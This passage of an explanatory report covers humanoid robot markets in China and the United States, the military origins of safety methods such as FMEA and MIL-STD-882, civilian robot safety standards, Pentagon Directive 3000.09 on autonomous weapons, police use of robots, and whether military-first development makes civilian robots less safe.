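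The customers seem to be overwhelmingly civilian. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three leading Chinese makers. One sells research robots to laboratories, another sells factory robots to car makers, and the third runs robots in shops and pharmacies. AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, has shown its robots performing a tea ceremony at a theme park. Some humanoids now work on factory lines, but Liao describes these deployments as trials.

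Shipments on this scale do not show that dexterity has reached volume use. A university may buy a humanoid to study walking, and a theme park may buy one because visitors like it. Neither buyer needs the robot to handle unfamiliar objects reliably. Humanoids have reached mass production before many customers depend on their hands, which reverses the usual order, in which routine use comes before volume use.

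Humanoid makers nevertheless earn substantial revenue. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, or about \$300 million, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. That is about eleven times the known American military funding for humanoids. Unitree's revenue was 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months, though it also sells four-legged robots.

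### China's state as a customer and a planner

Chinese makers accounted for more than 97 percent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). IDC puts China's share at about 78 percent, perhaps because it counts where the robots went instead of who made them. If so, both figures would fit an industry that sells mostly at home and supplies most foreign buyers.

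In November 2023 China's industry ministry published a plan for humanoids that called for mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. In March 2025 the government named embodied AI as an industry of the future and announced a state-backed fund that it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan over twenty years for robotics, AI and other new technologies. State media now count robotics, AI and innovative medicine as the "new new three" strategic sectors (People's Daily, *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments*, 2026).

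This policy is hard to classify as either military demand or civilian demand. The state wants an export industry and robots for its factories, and it is willing to support companies before they have enough customers. But Unitree and AgiBot also have private investors, and Unitree began selling shares to the public in August 2026. Both companies also benefit from cheap motors, batteries and sensors from China's electronics and car industries.

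China has a long-standing policy, called military-civil fusion, of making civilian technology and companies serve the armed forces as well, so a grant to a civilian robot maker may also be intended to help the military. China does not publish a defence budget detailed enough to show how much it spends on robots, so nobody outside the government can reliably separate civilian from military funding.

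China's military has shown interest in four-legged robots. In a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. That November, the military invited bids for robot dogs that could scout in groups and clear explosives. Larger four-legged "robot wolves" appeared in the military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Exercises and parades are poor evidence that soldiers rely on these robots every day, and there is even less public evidence that Chinese soldiers use humanoids.

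The robot dog in Cambodia resembled one of Unitree's commercial models. Unitree says it does not sell to the Chinese military, and in 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots. But anyone can buy a commercial robot through a dealer and add a gun. This is probably another case of spin-on, since Unitree was already selling four-legged robots to civilians.

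Robot abilities arrived in a similar order in China and the United States. Chinese companies sold drones and ran driverless taxis before they had humanoids that could do varied work with their hands. This supports the explanation that technical difficulty determines the order, but it is not fully independent evidence, because Chinese engineers could read American research and buy many of the same parts.

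### The figures side by side

The table gives the main sums by ability and by payer. They cover different periods, so they show only rough differences in scale.

| Ability | Payer | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous or remote-controlled aircraft | Pentagon | \$9.4 billion | Requested for 2026 |
| Autonomous or remote-controlled sea and underwater craft | Pentagon | \$2.4 billion | Requested for 2026 |
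| Autonomous ground systems | Pentagon | \$210 million | Requested for 2026 |
| Software for machines that work together | Pentagon | \$4.5 billion | Requested for 2027; not approved |
| All of DAWG's work | Pentagon | \$225.9 million | Received for 2026 |
| Autonomous driving on roads | Waymo's investors | \$16 billion | Raised in February 2026 |
| Dexterity and walking in humanoids | US armed forces | About \$27 million | Reported contracts and follow-on pool |
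| Dexterity and general robot control | Investors in Figure, Physical Intelligence and Skild AI | About \$3 billion | Raised from September 2025 to January 2026 |
| Mixed uses of humanoids | AgiBot's customers | About \$300 million | Revenue in the first half of 2026 |

Field robustness has no row in the table because buyers seldom pay for it separately. Its cost is part of the price of a tougher motor, a better radio or a repair contract. Spending \$16.85 billion on machines may do more for robustness than spending the same sum on research, if the forces use the machines and report what breaks. The published figures cannot show whether the forces will do so.

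### Is defence buying what civilians built?

Current budgets cannot explain the order in which earlier robot abilities arrived. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, five years before the Pentagon first gave autonomy its own budget category. Abilities may even influence budgets, because buyers become willing to pay for an ability once it works. In that case, the large military requests for drones in 2026 would be a result of drones' success in Ukraine.

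Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, also told reporters that the roughly \$70 billion for drones was "all going into existing systems and technologies". When the Pentagon buys small attack drones, whose cheap parts came from consumer markets, it is largely buying an ability that civilian money helped create.

A drone that accompanies a fighter jet into battle, or refuels one in the air, is expensive and has no civilian equivalent. The Pentagon pays for the design as well as the finished aircraft, though it can still use commercial chips and software. Military demand probably decides when these machines enter service.

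New military money is most likely to speed up software for coordinating large groups of machines. Civilian customers have some use for it, in warehouses for example, but few need dozens of drones to keep cooperating while an enemy jams their radios. If Congress provided the \$4.5 billion, that ability might well mature years earlier. The same budget would do little for robot hands, whose progress would still depend mainly on private investors and, in China, on the state.

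## Which safety rules have civilian robots taken from the military?

The US military has given civilian robotics ways of analysing danger, but few specific rules. An engineer who assesses a warehouse robot lists the ways its parts can fail and ranks each danger by severity and likelihood. American forces wrote procedures for both long before warehouse robots were sold. The limits on how a robot may touch a person and the rules for how it must stop came mostly from factories and other civilian industries.

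Most of these rules are standards, technical requirements that committees of engineers agree on. They are voluntary until a law, a contract or an insurer requires them. Two international bodies, ISO for most industries and the IEC for electrical equipment, publish most of the relevant standards.

### Listing what can break

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is usually traced to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure of November 1949. Barsalou (2024) notes in *75 Years of FMEAs* that authors disagree about when FMEA was invented and by which organisation. Some credit Ford with inventing it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were already using it by then.

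Formal versions of the method became common only in the 1960s, when aerospace companies needed them. American automotive and aerospace engineers published their own procedure in 1967. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced separate military versions from 1974 and 1977.

The Department of Defense procedure requires an engineer to go through a machine part by part, list each part's probable failures, describe how each failure would affect the whole system, and rank the failures by severity. The engineer also identifies single failure points, where one broken part would disable the system.

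The 1980 version can put a number on each failure. Let $\lambda$ be how often the part fails per hour, $\alpha$ the share of its failures that take this particular form, $\beta$ the chance that such a failure causes the feared harm, and $t$ the hours of use. The criticality of the failure is

$$C = \beta\,\alpha\,\lambda\,t.$$

Suppose the brake on a robot arm fails twice in a million hours, 30 percent of those failures leave it open, and an open brake has a 10 percent chance of dropping the arm on someone. Over 10,000 hours, $C$ is 0.0006, or six injuries for every 10,000 brakes.

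The military method classes each failure by its effect on the mission as well as on people and equipment, according to a guide by the Reliability Analysis Center. Car makers adapted it by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the three scores. A possibly fatal failure scoring 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 therefore ranks below a minor one scoring 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 2019 the American and German car industries dropped the multiplication in their joint handbook and gave severity more weight.

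### Ranking danger by severity and likelihood

The second practice taken from the military, system safety, came from work on nuclear missiles. Engineers had traditionally found an aircraft's faults by flying it and then fixed them, but this was too dangerous with a missile full of explosive fuel. In the early 1960s, the US Air Force began requiring its missile contractors to look for hazards during design. The need became obvious when four Atlas missiles exploded in their silos between June 1963 and May 1964.

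The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1969), known as MIL-STD-882, extended the approach to everything the military bought, from ships to electronics. *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) replaced it and added likelihood to the existing ranking by severity. The department last revised the standard in September 2023. The standard's stated approach is to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risks that remain.

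The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, combines the two rankings as follows. The probabilities are for the whole life of one item.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic (death) | Critical (lasting partial disability) | Marginal (lost working days) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
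| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The assessed level of a risk determines who has to accept it. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one needs approval from a service's most senior purchasing official.

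MIL-STD-882E treats software separately because nobody can estimate the chance of a programming mistake the way they estimate brake wear. It ranks software by the harm it could do and how much control it has. Software that runs dangerous hardware without giving a person time to intervene gets the most thorough checks.

### From missiles to machine guards

Functional safety is engineering that keeps protective functions, such as stopping a robot when somebody opens a gate, from failing dangerously more often than a stated rate. The main general standard, IEC 61508, appeared in parts between 1998 and 2000 and was a response to a civilian problem. Factories and chemical plants were replacing simple electrical relays with computers, and inspectors did not know how to judge whether a computer could be trusted with an emergency shutdown. British and German safety bodies had written guidance in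 the 1980s, after accidents such as the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, which killed 28 people.

The military influence is visible in the vocabulary. In an example risk table in an annex to IEC 61508, the four severities are catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. The likelihoods run from frequent to improbable, like the Pentagon's, with "incredible" added at the end. FMEA is one of the techniques engineers use to show they have met the standard.

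IEC 61508 goes further than the Pentagon's table by setting four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum rate of dangerous failures. Machine builders more often use ISO 13849-1, which has five performance levels, from *a* to *e*. It developed from a 1996 European standard for machine controls and has included failure rates since 2006.

| Performance level | Nearest SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them in continuous use |
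|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The engineer determines the level a protective function needs by asking whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. A serious injury with frequent exposure requires level *d* if people can usually avoid it and level *e* if they cannot.

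These rates look very safe for a single machine but less so for a large fleet. Suppose 10,000 robots each work 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 40 million hours. At the worst rate that level *d* allows, a given protective function would fail dangerously 40 times a year across the fleet. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause injury only if the function is needed while it is broken.

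The levels apply to protective functions and barely cover cases where a neural network fails to notice a person even though all of its hardware is working. Robot makers therefore often use learned software for the task and add a simpler safety system, such as a certified laser scanner that slows the robot when anything comes close.

Civilian industry would probably have developed similar methods without the military. The British chemical company ICI worked out its own procedure for finding hazards in the 1960s, and nuclear engineers were calculating the odds of reactor accidents by the 1970s. But the Pentagon had an early, well-documented method and thousands of contractors who had to learn it, which is reason to think it sped up civilian industry's development of such methods.

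### Factory accidents and the fence

The rules written specifically for robots came from civilian industry. In January 1979, a robot arm killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in Michigan when he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. In 1981, another killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan. The American robot industry published a safety standard in 1986, and ISO followed with ISO 10218 in 1992. The basic approach was to keep people and moving robots apart, usually with a fence and a gate that stopped the robot when someone opened it.

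By 2011, ISO 10218 required a robot's safety functions to meet performance level *d* unless a risk assessment justified a different level. It also required that no single fault disable the protection. The committee that wrote the standard drew its members from robot makers, their customers and safety institutes.

Collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, needed a rule about touch. ISO published one in 2016, drawing on a study at the University of Mainz in Germany in which researchers pressed a device against 100 volunteers until they felt pain. The rule treats the body as a spring. If $F$ is the largest force allowed on a part of the body, $k$ is that part's stiffness, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the moving masses of the person and the robot, the highest permitted closing speed is

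$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}.$$

For a brief blow to the chest, the document allows a force of 280 newtons and assumes a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kilograms. A robot arm with 20 kilograms of moving mass could then approach at about half a metre per second, but MIL-STD-882 contains no similar calculation.

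The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the rules on physical contact between robots and people and added cybersecurity requirements. It also divided robots into two classes with different safety requirements and specified which protective functions a robot needs. The standard excludes military and law-enforcement robots.

### Care homes and driverless cars

Demand from an ageing population, more than any accident, led to ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots published in 2014. These robots include mobile servants, machines that people wear to help them move, and machines that carry people. A machine that lifts someone out of bed can't be fenced off like an industrial robot. Japan, which hoped to sell such machines, paid for much of the testing behind the standard. One of the first certified products was a Panasonic bed, half of which turns into a wheelchair. ISO 13482 uses the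 same performance levels that apply to factory machines, so some military thinking reached it indirectly. It too excludes military robots.

Driverless cars exposed a gap in all of these methods. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing how it classified her, and the safety driver was not watching the road. No part had broken, so an analysis of broken parts would not have found the problem.

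UL 4600, a safety standard that the American organisation UL published in 2020, is designed for vehicles with no human driver to fall back on. Its main author was Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University. A company following the standard must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It must address a long list of things that could go wrong and keep checking its assumptions once the vehicles are on the road. The standard doesn't set a failure rate or a driving test.

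UL 4600 is a civilian rule with some military connections. Koopman had worked on safety systems for an experimental uncrewed Army vehicle. Safety cases became widespread in Britain after the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which killed 167 people, and Britain's armed forces adopted them too. After one of their Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been treated as a formality and was full of errors.

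### Robots that fall when they stop

A humanoid robot falls over when it loses power, but nearly every machine safety rule is based on the assumption that a machine is safest with its power off. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor can release about 600 joules in a fall. That is nearly 400 times the roughly 1.6 joules that the formula for collaborative robots allows in a blow to the chest, although only part of the falling robot's energy would go into a person underneath.

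DARPA paid for some of the earliest robots that could balance on rough ground, but that research produced no ready-made rule for using them next to people. ISO's robotics committee is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. Engineers from Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics are helping to draft it. It was still a working draft in 2025, and ISO standards usually take about three years. Until it is finished, humanoid makers have to adapt rules meant for other machines, and customers commonly keep people out of the robot's working area.

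### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomy

The best-known military rule for autonomous machines is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

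That phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. This is misleading, because the directive sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that choose their own targets.

Tests must be realistic and include an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. Engineers must test again after changing the software, and must show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research at the first and the head of purchasing at the second.

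The requirement for senior reviews has large exceptions. Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming attacks can skip the reviews if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, can skip them too. This group would probably include many of the drones in Ukraine that lock on to a target after the pilot picks it. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, such as robots that only carry supplies.

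Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 text kept many of the first version's shortcomings. Breaking Defense described the rewrite as mostly clarification, with a flowchart and a new working group but no major new limits on development.

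The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a rushed rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego 2026). The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton 2026) still treated that version as current on 23 September, nearly three weeks after the deadline.

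Wood and Hamilton explain that retraining a model on recent battlefield data makes it more useful, but even a small change in the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can also take longer than building the next. They want legal and operational advisers to work inside defence companies during development, so that the final review doesn't start from nothing.

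The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate Armed Services Committee draft that would write the directive's review process into law and define human judgement in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association is unsure whether the Senate text will get through Congress.

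No civilian robot rule appears to have copied Directive 3000.09. The European Union's similar-sounding requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI grew out of European work on data protection and trustworthy AI. Civilian rules came first in one respect, because American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, five years before the Senate committee proposed its database. The directive requires weapons to follow MIL-STD-882E, which belongs to an older military tradition whose general method civilian engineers did adopt.

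### What happens when a military robot changes hands

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who makes them. If an army lends a scouting robot to a fire brigade, even temporarily, the robot's AI comes under the act, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure it complies. A company that sells the same system to armies and civilians must follow the act for that system, although the army's military use remains exempt.

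The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The exclusion depends on the machine's design, so an ordinary factory robot is still covered if an army buys it. Good performance in a war doesn't qualify a robot built for soldiers for the civilian market.

To sell a former military robot to European builders, a company would have to assess its risks in civilian use, fix any problems it found, and assemble a technical file before putting the CE mark on the machine. Data from the PackBot's years with American troops could help show what breaks, but it would not replace any of those steps. If a buyer later changed the robot and created a new hazard, the buyer could take on the legal duties of a manufacturer.

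The regulation also covers areas its predecessor barely addressed. An independent body must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function. Autonomous mobile machines must let a supervisor check on them and stop them from a distance, and makers must protect safety software against tampering.

The United States has no equivalent approval for workplace robots. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on employers' general duty to protect workers, often using the industry's voluntary standards as a guide. The Pentagon controls the release of equipment from its own stocks and may require the removal of military features first.

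### Bomb robots and the police

Military ground robots reach American streets mainly through police forces. A 1996 law lets the Pentagon give surplus equipment to local police, who have received hundreds of robots this way, mostly for bomb disposal. Police also buy similar robots directly from military suppliers.

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation and gunfire, the police put about a pound of explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to a wall near him and set off the charge. It was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. A grand jury declined to charge the officers. The robot, an Andros made by a subsidiary of the defence company Northrop Grumman, was not military surplus; the city had bought it. American soldiers in Iraq had reportedly improvised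 a similar weapon by strapping mines to small scouting robots.

An operator controlled the Dallas police robot throughout the 2016 killing, and it worked as intended. A required performance level, which rates how reliably a machine's safety functions work, would not have affected the killing. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, binds only the Pentagon. The question for lawmakers was who should be allowed to use a robot as a weapon, and when.

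A 2021 California law regulates police use of military equipment, which it defines to include remotely controlled ground vehicles and drones, wherever the police obtained them. A police department must publish a policy for this equipment, get its elected local council or board to approve the policy, and report each year on how it used the equipment.

The law required San Francisco to decide in public. In November 2022, its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work. Only a few senior officers could have given the order. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and temporarily banned lethal use. Oakland police dropped a similar proposal that autumn after public objections.

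In New York, the dispute was about surveillance and cost. The police department began trying out Boston Dynamics' Spot in 2020 and cut its lease short in 2021 after residents objected to a robot dog in public housing. In 2023 the city announced it would buy two of the robots.

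## Does a military-first order make civilian robots less safe?

Companies use standards to decide what to check, but engineers rarely design a robot from scratch. They reuse motors, software, recorded data and test routines from earlier machines. If an army was the first large buyer of those machines, civilian robots may keep design choices that made sense only for soldiers. The evidence that this happens is patchy, and some of the worst known security flaws in walking robots were in models sold mainly to civilians.

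### How an early buyer could shape later robots

A military-first order can cause harm only if an army is the first large customer for an ability, its needs differ from those of civilians, later makers copy what it bought, and nobody corrects the mismatch before civilians use the robot.

The first condition often fails. Consumers bought small drones in large numbers before armies did, and driverless taxis carried passengers before the US Marines signed a production contract for autonomous ground vehicles. Bomb-disposal robots do meet the condition. Off-road driving and software for large groups of machines may meet it next, because few civilians pay for either.

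Copying does happen. In August 2026, Martina, reporting for Reuters, traced Unitree's robot dogs to a research alliance that the US Army funded from 2010 to 2020. In 2016, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania replaced the heavy central gearboxes in walking robots with motors in the legs, so that the robots could sense the ground better. Engineers at MIT built on that work in a small robot called Mini Cheetah. One of them, Ben Katz, told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently. The Army's researchers had published their findings openly, so Unitree did nothing improper by using them.

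Some of the software has the same origin. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the built-in software of every Unitree model as descended from MIT's Cheetah code.

It is much less clear that Unitree copied anything dangerous. The slight give in its robots' legs probably makes them safer for anyone they bump into. The Army had paid for research rather than ordering thousands of robots, so the design did not come with a list of military requirements.

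Data may matter more in robots that learn. In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026), Boston Dynamics' chief legal officer told Congress that data from real deployments is the most useful kind for improving a robot. He also expects new abilities to favour whichever robot is already dominant. If soldiers supplied most of the early data, a robot might learn to handle muddy ground but learn almost nothing about operating around toddlers.

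However, armies often keep their recordings to themselves, and then civilian makers would not get the data. Much of the new data will also come from civilian work. China, for example, wants to deploy 10,000 humanoids in more than 100 kinds of use by the end of 2026. Fiorillo made his point about data while arguing that the American government should buy more robots, which Boston Dynamics sells. It is an industry view that still needs measurements to support it.

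The argument that civilian robots inherit military test methods is weaker. The rules on fencing robots off and on their contact with people came from factories, and European law requires a company to assess a former military robot again for civilian use. In the United States, a maker could more easily rely on old military tests that mainly checked whether the machine did its job.

Engineers may also carry habits from one project to the next. Gavin Kenneally worked on the Army-funded research at Pennsylvania and then founded Ghost Robotics, whose first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs. But the engineers who went from DARPA's races to Google did not bring a military tolerance for losses. Google kept safety drivers in its cars for years, and according to Waymo's own published analysis, its driverless taxis have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

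### When the radio link fails

DJI (2025) lists automatic return after a lost link among the safety features it was the first to introduce. Many attack drones in Ukraine keep flying when they lose the link, because a drone that turned back whenever it was jammed would be useless there.

This is a difference between war and peace more than between soldiers and civilians. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from flying back to base as it should have, and it strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

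Stopping is not always safe either. A stopped delivery robot is a nuisance on a pavement but a serious danger on a railway crossing, so its maker has to choose the response for each place where it will work. The response is usually a software setting, so changing it for civilian customers should take little work. The danger is that someone forgets to change the setting, or changes it without testing the robot again.

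### Jamming, geofences and remote identification

Resistance to jamming can support geofencing, in which software keeps a drone out of places such as airports. The software needs the drone's position, so a second way of navigating helps when satellite signals fail. But some airports and police forces use jammers to stop drones that endanger aircraft, and those jammers would probably fail against a drone built to resist an enemy's.

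Remote identification is harder to reconcile with war. A civilian drone broadcasts its identity and position so that officials can find the pilot, but on a battlefield the enemy can use the same broadcast to target the pilot. In 2022 Ukrainian officials complained that Russian troops were finding Ukrainian pilots with DJI's own detection equipment, and soldiers have since flown DJI drones with altered software that hides the signal. If someone later sold one of these drones to a civilian, officials could not identify it.

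DJI's decision to drop its geofences, the best-known retreat from geofencing, seems to have had nothing to do with the military. DJI introduced them voluntarily in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones. On 13 January 2025 it began replacing them in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, having done much the same in several European countries a year earlier. DJI argued that official maps and remote identification now worked better than its geofences, and that regulators hold the pilot responsible. Some people suspected DJI of retaliating against the American government, which it denied, according to AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*.

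Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that the change also removed geofencing from models under 250 grams. Their pilots can switch off remote identification, so these drones can fly without either safeguard. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, cited "substantial evidence" that geofencing had made flying safer. DJI answered that it had seen no sign of greater risk in Europe, according to The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing*.

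A few days before DJI removed its geofences, one of its small drones damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles, so the removal did not cause that collision. DJI built its business on civilian sales, yet it withdrew a safeguard that no regulator had required. A binding rule would have protected the safeguard better than selling to civilians first did.

### Machines that the owner can afford to lose

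An engineer deciding whether to add a backup part can compare its price with the losses it should prevent. Let $c$ be the price of the part and $\Delta p$ the amount by which it lowers the chance of a crash over the drone's life. If $V$ is the value of the drone and $H$ the average harm that a crash does to other people and their property, the part pays for itself when

$$\Delta p\,(V + H) > c.$$

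Suppose a \$200 backup makes a \$3,300 drone 5 percentage points less likely to crash. Over empty ground, the average harm from a crash, $H$, is close to zero, so the backup saves \$165 on average. That is less than its price, and a sensible army leaves it out. Over a town, where the average crash might do \$2,000 of harm, the backup saves \$265 and should be included. The army's design is therefore wrong for the town, even though it makes sense over empty ground.

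A civilian company could also leave out the backup if it never had to pay for $H$, but liability law and insurance normally make it pay. An army fighting for its survival has more urgent concerns than $H$.

### One operator for many robots

Military and civilian buyers both want one person to supervise several robots. At Robins Air Force Base in Georgia, the security-robot company Asylon is combining drones, robot dogs and Agility's humanoid Digit into one system for inspecting aircraft. Asylon aims for one operator for at least five robots, according to 商傳媒's *美國空軍引進雙足人形機器人 投入戰機維修檢測* (2026).

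Suppose that each robot needs help 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. While the operator of five robots is busy with one of them, the chance that at least one of the other four also needs help is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19.$$

With twenty robots it rises to 62 percent. In practice, robots often need help at the same time. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests to the company's staff to confirm what to do, and the surge left some cars waiting in the road.

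The number of staff needed to oversee robots safely depends on how long each robot can wait for help. A humanoid beside a parked aircraft can stand still for ten minutes, but a robotaxi stopped at a junction may block an ambulance. A staffing ratio that worked at an air base would therefore be poor evidence of what is safe in a city. But taxi companies already have their own reasons to cut staff, so they could understaff their fleets even without a military example.

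### Secret failures

American companies have to report crashes that involve automated vehicles, while armies have much more freedom to keep accidents private. In 2014 the Washington Post counted more than 400 serious crashes of large American military drones since 2001. It used the military's own investigation files, which it had to obtain through freedom-of-information requests.

China made disclosure harder still in March 2025, when it introduced new limits on what anyone may publish about its military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, that Unitree could not legally reveal how the army uses its robots even if it knew. Civilian owners of the same model might therefore never learn of a fault that injured a soldier.

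Civilian companies also hide safety problems. In October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators and later admitted that the report was false. It paid penalties and lost its permit to run driverless cars in California. Such penalties are possible only where the law requires companies to report, and whether it does matters more to safety than whether the first customers were soldiers.

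### Why a combat record cannot show that a robot is safe

If 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year among people, they work 20 million hours in total. A failure is dangerous if it could injure somebody nearby. The expected number of dangerous failures each year is the total hours multiplied by the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year across the fleet |
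|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20 |
| 1 in ten million | 2 |

These rates are the two ends of performance level *d*, the usual requirement for the protective functions of industrial robots. A single robot would look excellent in a demonstration at either rate, because it would run an average of 500 years before a dangerous failure at the worse rate and 5,000 at the better one.

A combat record cannot tell them apart. Ukraine counted about 203,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots from January to November 2026. If each lasted two hours, which is a guess, the robots worked for about 406,000 hours. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the chance of having none at all in that time is

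$$e^{-0.406} \approx 0.67.$$

At one dangerous failure per ten million hours, the chance of a perfect record is 96 percent, so a perfect record would be likely at either rate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one per million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 1.5 million such missions. For one per ten million hours, they need ten times as many.

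Mission counts also measure whether a robot completed its task rather than whether it operated safely. A supply robot whose brakes fail on an empty track can still deliver its load and count as a success, while one that hits a mine counts as a loss even if it was working properly. The people most at risk in civilian use, such as children and hospital patients, are rarely on these routes. Since soldiers steer most of these robots, the totals provide very little evidence of whether a robot would notice a person without an operator's help.

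The civilian fleet of 10,000 robots would run for 30 million hours in a year and a half. That is enough to test the better rate, but the public would be exposed to the robots' actual rate, whatever it was, during the test. Engineers therefore have to estimate the rate beforehand from data on parts, tests with deliberately broken components, and simulations. A military buyer could pay for that work, but would have to request it separately from a count of completed missions.

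### What military buyers add

A military can be a demanding customer in ways that later help civilians. *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* (South, 2026) reports that the Air Force depot chose Asylon partly because its robots kept working in bad weather at a 2025 trial. Asylon's staff now visit every month to test radio coverage, battery life, flight corridors and control software. Few first customers would accept a year of such testing before relying on the product. None of these tests covers what happens when a robot bumps into a mechanic, so the depot would need separate tests for that.

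Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robot dogs, mostly to military and government customers who use them in harsh conditions. Each costs more than \$165,000, according to Martina, while Unitree's Go2 starts at \$1,600. Military buyers pay for toughness that most civilians would not buy, but civilians could benefit if the parts become cheaper.

DARPA has also paid for some of the best work on robot security. In a programme that began in 2012, engineers rewrote the control software of a small quadcopter and an uncrewed helicopter, and used mathematical proofs to rule out whole classes of programming mistakes. Professional hackers had taken over the original quadcopter but could not break into the new version. Anyone can now use the core of that software, an operating-system kernel called seL4, for free.

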